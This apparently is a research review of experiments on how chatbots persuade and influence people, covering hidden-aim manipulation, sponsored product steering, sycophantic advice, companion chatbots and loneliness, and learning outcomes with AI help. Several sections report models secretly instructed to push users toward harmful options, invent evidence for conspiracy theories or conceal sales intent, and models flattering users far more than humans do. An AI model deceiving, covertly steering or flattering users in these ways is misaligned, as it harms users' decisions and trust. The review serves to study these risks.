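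The results also depended heavily on the developer. In the last experiment, four newer models had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theory when told to, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and lowered belief in it by 14 points.

### Whose aim, and whose facts

These results suggest that a chatbot's persuasiveness is a poor indicator of whether it is helping anyone. Quickly supplying relevant claims moved people both towards the truth and away from it, depending on what the person writing the instructions wanted and whether the claims were true.

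The argument depends on people being unable to check claims during a conversation, which seems right. A participant in Costello and colleagues' experiments encountered about a dozen checkable claims bearing on her theory in one conversation. If she became more confident because the claims seemed relevant and she had no particular reason to doubt them, she was reasoning sensibly, and would have been even if someone had made them all up. Practice with chatbots may help a little, since frequent users were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

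Making chatbots tell the truth is an obvious remedy, but it is somewhat less effective than the table suggests. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot instructed to promote a theory accurately didn't promote it at all, and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it had 64% of the standard chatbot's effect. Well-chosen truths can still mislead, as in Chandra and colleagues' model. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory, belief rose by about 11 points.

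Accuracy is even less useful as a test for manipulation in politics, where there are usually true things to say on both sides. A chatbot meant to help a voter decide would give her the best evidence for each position, while one meant to persuade her would give her only the evidence for one side. Every sentence could still be correct, but Klenk would call this manipulation. That sounds harsh when the chatbot is openly arguing for one side, but much less so when the voter thinks she is getting neutral advice.

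### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions to make with a chatbot's help. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to respond to an emotional difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. One chatbot was meant to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

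With the two manipulative chatbots, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions and 42% of emotional ones. With the helpful chatbot, they did so in 13% of emotional decisions and either 28% or 36% of financial ones (the paper gives both figures). The helpful chatbot also led people to switch to the best option in roughly 30% of decisions, which the manipulative ones seldom did. The manipulative chatbot given only a hidden aim did not differ significantly in its effect from the one also given a list of tactics.

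Most people didn't seem to notice the manipulation. At least three-quarters of those who had talked to a manipulative chatbot called it helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive, rising to 29% when the chatbot had the list of tactics. In the emotional decisions, fewer than one in ten did. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have suspected one without saying so.

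Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied hidden aims in a much larger experiment, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, secretly favoured one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided, so the experiment measured what conversation adds to slanted information. Conversation added most in finance and least in health, where the chatbot did worse than the cards on one measure. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from experiments with only British or American participants may not apply elsewhere.

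Some of the chatbots had instructions to use tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear, while others had only the hidden goal and a warning not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30% of the first group's replies and 9% of the second's, yet the two groups usually changed minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging opponents and sowing doubt were associated with more. These are only correlations, since a chatbot may appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade. Still, the number of guilt appeals a chatbot makes is often a poor measure of its influence.

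Companies have a commercial reason to hide their aims when people are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue to be "sponsored". Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

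| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

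Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot was instructed to sell. Hiding the sales effort reduced the chatbot's success by a third, but it was still far more successful than the search engine. The warning and labels helped some people notice the sales effort but did not significantly change what they chose.

Labels may affect trust more than choices. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), nearly half the participants noticed no adverts in a chatbot's answers even when the answers carried a disclosure. People found answers with undisclosed adverts more credible and helpful than answers without adverts, but when the adverts were disclosed they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. An earlier shopping experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), offered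 a choice of two products and estimated that about 36% of people would have picked the other one if the assistant had steered them the other way.

Whether the book buyers lost much is less clear. The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse than the rest, and people were about as willing to give up a dollar to keep their book however they had found it. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, from between 30% and 39%. So some people minded the sponsorship, but most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. A sponsor selling a bad product would do more damage. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment did choose bad products, but those products were imaginary.

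### Whether it happens in ordinary use

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to discuss a subject a researcher had picked. The subject may never come up in ordinary life. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people mostly want practical help even when their conversations with chatbots touch on politics. Looking for information, writing and dealing with documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for in these conversations.

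Velez and colleagues tested how much this matters. They built a working chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject would fit naturally. Another was an ordinary chatbot, and some of its users had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

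Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The hidden version failed largely because many users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those who did encounter the subject was about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because the hiddenchatbot could raise the policy only in passing. When the same researchers paid users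 to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

This result is reassuring about a company that wants to change the public's mind on a policy without anyone noticing, but less so about advice. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up basic income, whereas someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy, or what to do about a friend who has stopped calling, has already given the chatbot a chance to influence them. The result also doesn't cover writing assistants that shift opinions as they draft, or chatbots that validate what users already think. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so unpaid users might have given the chatbot even fewer chances to mention basic income.

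## Experiments on flattery, personal advice and AI companionship

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel probably already has a view on it and can tell only one side, so the chatbot can influence that person just by agreeing. To test this, researchers have some people discuss a problem with a chatbot that takes their side and others with one that doesn't, then compare how the two groups see the problem.

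### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often language models agree with users. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about actions that could do harm, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed what the person had done or planned 49% more often than humans did.

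The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over three sets of prompts. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. The models cleared the person in 51% of the Reddit posts, all of which came from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The rates for advice requests and harmful actions leave out answers that took no clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the advice requests, so these chatbots weren't approving of nearly everything.

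Cheng and colleagues tested models available in 2025, and companies have since released many others. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### What one conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read one reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives.

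The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes this live experiment in most detail. The researchers asked people whether they had been in a situation very like one of four examples: boundaries in a relationship, getting involved in someone else's business, leaving someone out, and making someone uncomfortable. About half of those recruited had not, and took no further part. The other 800 discussed their conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds and could steer the conversation freely. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o treat their behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve matters, and change something about themselves.

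The table gives the difference that the flattering version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

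Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because eight rounds of chat can't easily override what people know about their own quarrels. It was also only an effect on intentions, since nobody checked whether anyone later apologised. In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person, which is a little closer to behaviour. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

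### Why people prefer the flattering version

People thought better of the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical chatbot's and were about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted both its competence and its integrity more, by 6% to 9%.

Participants didn't seem to realise that the chatbot was flattering them. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical chatbot, and in the second experiment the flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Stanford (2026) suggests that the measured language helps to hide the flattery. For example, when one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from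 a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. But people can recognise sycophancy when it is strong and a questionnaire asks about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones.

People's preference for the flattering answers matters because companies train chatbots on ratings like these. But users may have rated those answers highly because they felt supported during a quarrel, which is a real benefit.

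### Compared with whom?

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal Science, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the human comparison the study used to measure it. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes his objection that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk to one another, since humans flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

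Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on whether someone wants an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and that users often treat one chatbot as all of these. They compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the conflict because many users expect neutrality, and got similar results with paid online judges. This seems a fair answer, but it means the 49% compares chatbots with strangers. It is still unknown whether the user's own friends would have been as flattering as a chatbot.

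Meng's objection matters less for the experiments, which compared one chatbot with another. But the second chatbot told people they were in the wrong, so the gap between the two groups could come from flattery making people more self-righteous, criticism making them more contrite, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the design can't show how either group compares with people who decide without AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

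Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot, using a second step to remove validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so the two results don't flatly conflict. But together they suggest that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may be due to the critical chatbot.

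Apologising more isn't always better. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous situations for the live experiment, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A woman who has finally refused to lend her brother more money could be worse off if a critical chatbot persuaded her to make amends. The experiment does show that the chatbot's instructions, which had nothing to do with the facts of the quarrel, changed how people judged it.

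### Confidence, accuracy and how much flattery people want

Greater confidence is a problem only when it isn't matched by accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in that experiment, and only versions with stronger instructions sometimes did. In their own experiment, people who talked to an ordinary chatbot were more confident in their decisions than people who decided alone. They were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified.

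Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions, with three versions told to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic or be extremely sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. Accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the ordinary one and 9% for the extremely sycophantic one. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it had been told to stay polite. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary one.

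These ratings help explain why people preferred the more sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments but found the more sycophantic one less useful in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as the commercial ones of the time with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more flattering. People seem to dislike losing the agreement they are used to, but they don't seem to want much more of it. If so, competition won't necessarily make chatbots ever more flattering, but a company that made its chatbot much less agreeable might well lose users.

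In Naveed and Fain's study, the disagreement that people liked least had little measurable benefit for them. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and their final emails were of similar quality. Among those who discussed policy, people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to end up less confident than people who used the ordinary one were. Their lower confidence may have been an improvement, but this couldn't be checked because the questions had no agreed answers.

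### Three weeks of advice

To study what happens when people repeatedly take their problems to a chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some participants discussed personal dilemmas 12 times with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had no chatbot. The suggested topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a chatbot's agreement could do some harm.

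People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for those who used the neutral chatbot. Feeling understood by the chatbot didn't make them feel better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with others (5.51 on average against 5.70), but spent as much time with them.

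The drop in satisfaction is small, but a user would probably not trace it to the chatbot. Suppose a man tells his sister about a problem at work and she asks what his boss would say. After a week of feeling instantly understood by a chatbot, he might find her question tiresome, although she hasn't changed and it may be more useful than the chatbot's replies. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic version expected that making a friend, relative or partner understand would take more effort, and they felt less need to talk about the problem further.

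When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. The participants later reported following its advice, but the researchers found that this did not improve the participants' wellbeing.

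### Does a companion make people less lonely?

Short studies often find that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people rated their loneliness before and after each day's conversation with a chatbot. Their ratings fell by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6 before the conversation, a larger drop than they had expected. Loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group without the chatbot, perhaps because the daily questions about loneliness were a form of attention.

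Chatbots can seem much less beneficial when compared with other activities. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports an experiment with 296 students in their first term at university. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the diary. A fellow student is probably less attentive than a chatbot, but the two students may meet in person.

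Severely lonely people may benefit more, and for longer. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of very lonely students in China, in which conversations with the companion chatbot Replika reduced loneliness after one, three and five months. First-term students in general are less lonely and have more chances to meet people, so this result and the UBC one could both be right.

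*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is only a correlation, and people who are having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed them.

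Following people for longer gives some idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. A 12-month study by Folk and Dunn, summarised in Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), found that lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and that this use predicted more loneliness later. The study covered over 2,000 people and took account of major events such as break-ups and moves, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Neither result is as strong as one from a randomised trial, because someone who has begun to lose touch with friends might turn to a chatbot before a survey detects any loneliness.

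### Taking chatbots away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with software that blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw people in person more often, without any clear change in working hours. Mood and general wellbeing did not improve. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more autonomous and competent.

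Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a friend, since only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. ChatGPT would have answered better, but needing an answer gave them a reason to talk to somebody. By this account, the same chatbot answer can make a person more capable and slightly lonelier, even if it doesn't flatter them.

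The effects are small and self-reported by people who knew they had given up AI. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% in the two-week group, which stood to earn an $80 bonus. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

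### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots that behave like friends. They took a language model called Llama 3.1 and added a fixed pattern of numbers, v, to its internal activity as it produced each reply:

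adjusted activity = original activity + λ × v

With λ above zero, the chatbot became more relationship-seeking. It joked, expressed feelings and told users about itself. Below zero, it became cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five λ values between −1 and 1. Each person talked to the chatbot at that setting for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

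After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Over the month, they rated the two kinds about equally helpful.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the others, and it rose slightly faster with them over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, so some of it may be ordinary regret at finishing a routine. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study, people who had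 only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. But by their figures, wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics.

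The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but the lift faded over the month. They made no difference to emotional health or loneliness at the end. Moderately friendly versions, at a λ of about 0.5, produced the most attachment, while extremely friendly ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. Companies may therefore have been approaching the level that produces the most attachment just by training on ratings from short conversations, where friendliness is most appealing.

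People can form similar habits with activities other than AI companionship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily Replika conversations with three weeks of word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the conversations.

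### How relief and dependence fit together

Suppose a man rates his loneliness at 40 out of 100 most evenings, and talking to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes lowers it to 32. Because he now has someone to talk to, he stops ringing his brother, and over several months his usual evening level rises to 44. A conversation still lowers it by 8 points, to 36. He could truthfully say that the chatbot helps every evening, but his usual level of loneliness is higher than before he had it, and each evening he has a slightly stronger reason to open the app.

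A study that measured him only before and after conversations would find 8 points of relief every time and miss the 4-point rise. One that compared him after several months with similar people who never had the app could find the rise, but would miss the relief if it measured him in the mornings. The numbers are invented, and the relief is much better supported by experiments than the rise. Researchers need different comparisons to detect each effect:

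| Question | Comparison that could answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does a conversation bring relief? | Loneliness just before and just after it, against some other activity | *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, for the ratings before and after |
| Does the relief last? | Weeks with a chatbot against weeks with something else, measured between conversations | UBC Psychology |
| Does wanting outlast liking? | Repeated ratings of both by the same people, with randomly assigned versions | Kirk and colleagues |
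| Would regular users be better off with less? | Random assignment of existing users to stop | Zhao and colleagues |

Dependence is the hardest to detect because it can take longer to develop than most trials last. A trial that gave people an AI companion for a year and then withdrew it from half of them at random could distinguish attachment from benefit. If those who lost it were miserable for a week and then no lonelier than before the trial, they had been attached to something they didn't need. If they stayed lonelier than at the start, the companion might have been helping them, or it might have replaced the people they would otherwise have turned to. Researchers would also need a group that never had a companion to tell these two explanations apart.

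## Experiments on what people can do with generative tools and what they retain

Taking a tool away can also show what people learned while they had it. Suppose a student uses a chatbot to write an essay on carbon capture. The essay may well be better than one she could have written alone, and it may argue for a position she would never have reached herself. A week later, she may know more about carbon capture than if she had worked without the chatbot, or less. Marking the essay shows how well she works with the tool, but not what she can do without it or whether the argument is hers, so researchers have to test these separately.

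### Practising with a chatbot and taking the exam without one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in maths lessons at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a comparison group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

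An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with the unrestricted chatbot did 48% better in practice than the comparison group, while students with the tutoring version did 127% better. In the exam, those who had practised with the unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutoring version avoided most of this harm, but as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, this isn't evidence that it improved learning. At best, students who used it could solve problems alone about as well as if they had never used it.

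A much shorter session can have a similar effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, and lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, these people solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed more weak participants from the group without AI than from the group with it. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

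The loss was mostly among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people skipped problems, and concluded that AI help makes people less persistent. The evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, the overall skip rates (10% and 7%) were close enough that the difference could be due to chance, although people who had asked for answers did skip more. Participants also faced no penalty for wrong answers and earned no extra pay for correct ones. Someone who has just lost a tool that made a dull task easy might skip a problem out of irritation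 but still work hard at one that mattered to her.

### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment for Anthropic in which 52 programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution if asked. This group took about two minutes less on the tasks on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, though the point scores in the paper imply a gap nearer 15 percentage points.

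The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had more practice at it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
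| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are far too small to rank, and people who ask follow-up questions may learn more whatever tool they use. Still, the two highest scorers had the assistant write their code, as the people in the top row did, and then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked. This suggests that people can still learn when AI does the work if they go back over it afterwards.

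The instructions gave people little reason to do so, since Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. A programmer at work may face similar pressure, but one who set aside an afternoon to learn Trio would probably use the assistant differently.

### When AI help does teach

Students with time and a reason to learn have gained from ordinary chatbots. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI and provided GPT-4o, and about 70% of those allowed to use AI did so. Students knew that their performance would affect their earnings. In an unaided test immediately afterwards, those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than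 those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also rated their unaided essays higher.

Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, rather than having it write for them. Those who just had it write submitted better essays on the day but lost that advantage when they wrote alone a week later. They were only 9% of the AI users, about seven people, so their results are very uncertain.

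AI also taught well when researchers set it up as a tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people in summer 2026 on new questions modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. Between two unaided tests, participants spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call, or unrelated videos. The researchers used 13 AI tutors, each an ordinary model with two fairly simple sets of instructions. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors raised scores by about as much overall, though the study could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. The second test came right after the session, so the gains may have faded afterwards.

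An hour of tutoring from the cheapest model cost less than seven cents in computing, while Northcutt and colleagues put the price of a human tutor at $75. A student who could never have afforded a human tutor would otherwise have spent that hour studying alone.

Smaller trials have had similar results. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report on a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by a model trained for teaching solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with only human tutors.

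Experience may affect who learns from AI help. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps junior lawyers, unlike senior ones, can't see why a suggested clause is better than their own and can only accept it.

Outside experiments, students can also stop as soon as they have an answer. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and students with AI spent as long on the task as those without it. Ten years of records from an online maths platform suggest that students usually spend less time when they can use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used these records to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that involve moving things on the screen. In the nearly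 three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% for high school students, and there was no clear change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A class that had been getting 60% right would now get about 53%. The range of uncertainty runs from a fall of 2% to one of 44%, and the records don't show who used AI. In unsupervised tests the odds rose sharply, and Rismanchian and colleagues argue from this that AI must have caused the supervised fall. The rise mainly shows that students use AI when nobody is watching, and it could equally hide a loss of skill with another cause, such as less reading. The fall in study time is better evidence of AI's effect, because it began when ChatGPT appeared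 and supervised students' response times showed no similar change.

### Recording essay writers' brains

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used scalp electrodes to record brain activity while people wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no help. They reported that chatbot users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. They called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

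The study can't support such a broad conclusion. It had 54 participants, 18 in each group, and only 18 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people. They also found that the paper reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions on different pages. The study's measure of brain activity counts the connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't mean that a person's brain was doing little.

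The finding about quotations is easier to interpret but isn't very surprising, because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting a line tests whether someone understood the subject. People who used a search engine relied on a tool too, but they weren't clearly worse at quoting than people with no help.

### What a chatbot knows and what its user finds out

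On medical questions, people can do far worse than the tool could alone, even while they are using it. Bean and colleagues asked nearly 1,300 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some were given one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own judgement.

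Language models given medical scenarios directly identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, these users chose the right course of action less than 44% of the time and did no better on either task than people without a chatbot.

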